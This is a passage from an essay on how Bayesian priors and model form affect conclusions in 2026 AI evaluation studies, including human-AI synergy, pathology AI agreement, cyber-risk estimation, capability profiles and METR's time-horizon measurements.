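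*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) estimated how much AI assistance improves different people's performance. It still found that people benefit by different amounts when the priors pulled everyone's estimated benefit towards the same value. The study also estimated the role of theory of mind, the ability to infer what others are thinking. Under the widest prior, the point estimate hardly changed, but the 95% interval widened to include zero. The paper attributes this to limited data and not to dependence on the prior. Both can be true, because the prior has more influence when data are limited. Claiming that the effect differs from zero still requires defending a narrower prior.

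*Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) estimated how often an AI that reads breast-cancer slides agrees with human readers under two annotation conditions. Across four alternative sets of priors, the agreement rate stayed near 58%, varying by about 0.54 percentage points. The difference between the conditions varied by only 0.093 points, but its sign changed. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the conditions barely differ and gives no reason to call either one better. The paper rightly limits its claim of robustness to the priors it examined.

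*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes estimating risk with Bayesian networks, which link causes to outcomes through conditional probabilities. Analysts would vary the probabilities of the initial causes to see which ones change the final risk estimate most. *CENTRY* (2026) describes a monitoring system that starts with priors on the safety of an AI's data, hardware and models and updates them during operation. Varying these priors would also be useful, particularly in the first days of deployment, when there are few observations to correct a bad prior.

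Default priors also need attention in capability estimates. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives the logarithm of each capability a normal(3.0, 0.8) prior, which it describes as weakly informative. On the original scale, 95% of that prior lies between about 4 and 96. Raising the prior to the power 0.5 widens the range to between about 2 and 184. The choice of prior may hardly matter for an ability measured by hundreds of test items, but it could make a dangerous ability measured by only a few look more ordinary than it is.

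The form of the model can matter too. The research organisation METR measures AI progress by the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that an AI completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They used maximum likelihood, so there was no prior to vary. They found that difficulty for AI is almost flat across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, so going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but a safety threshold set at a tenfold increase would represent very different gains in ability depending on where the increase began.
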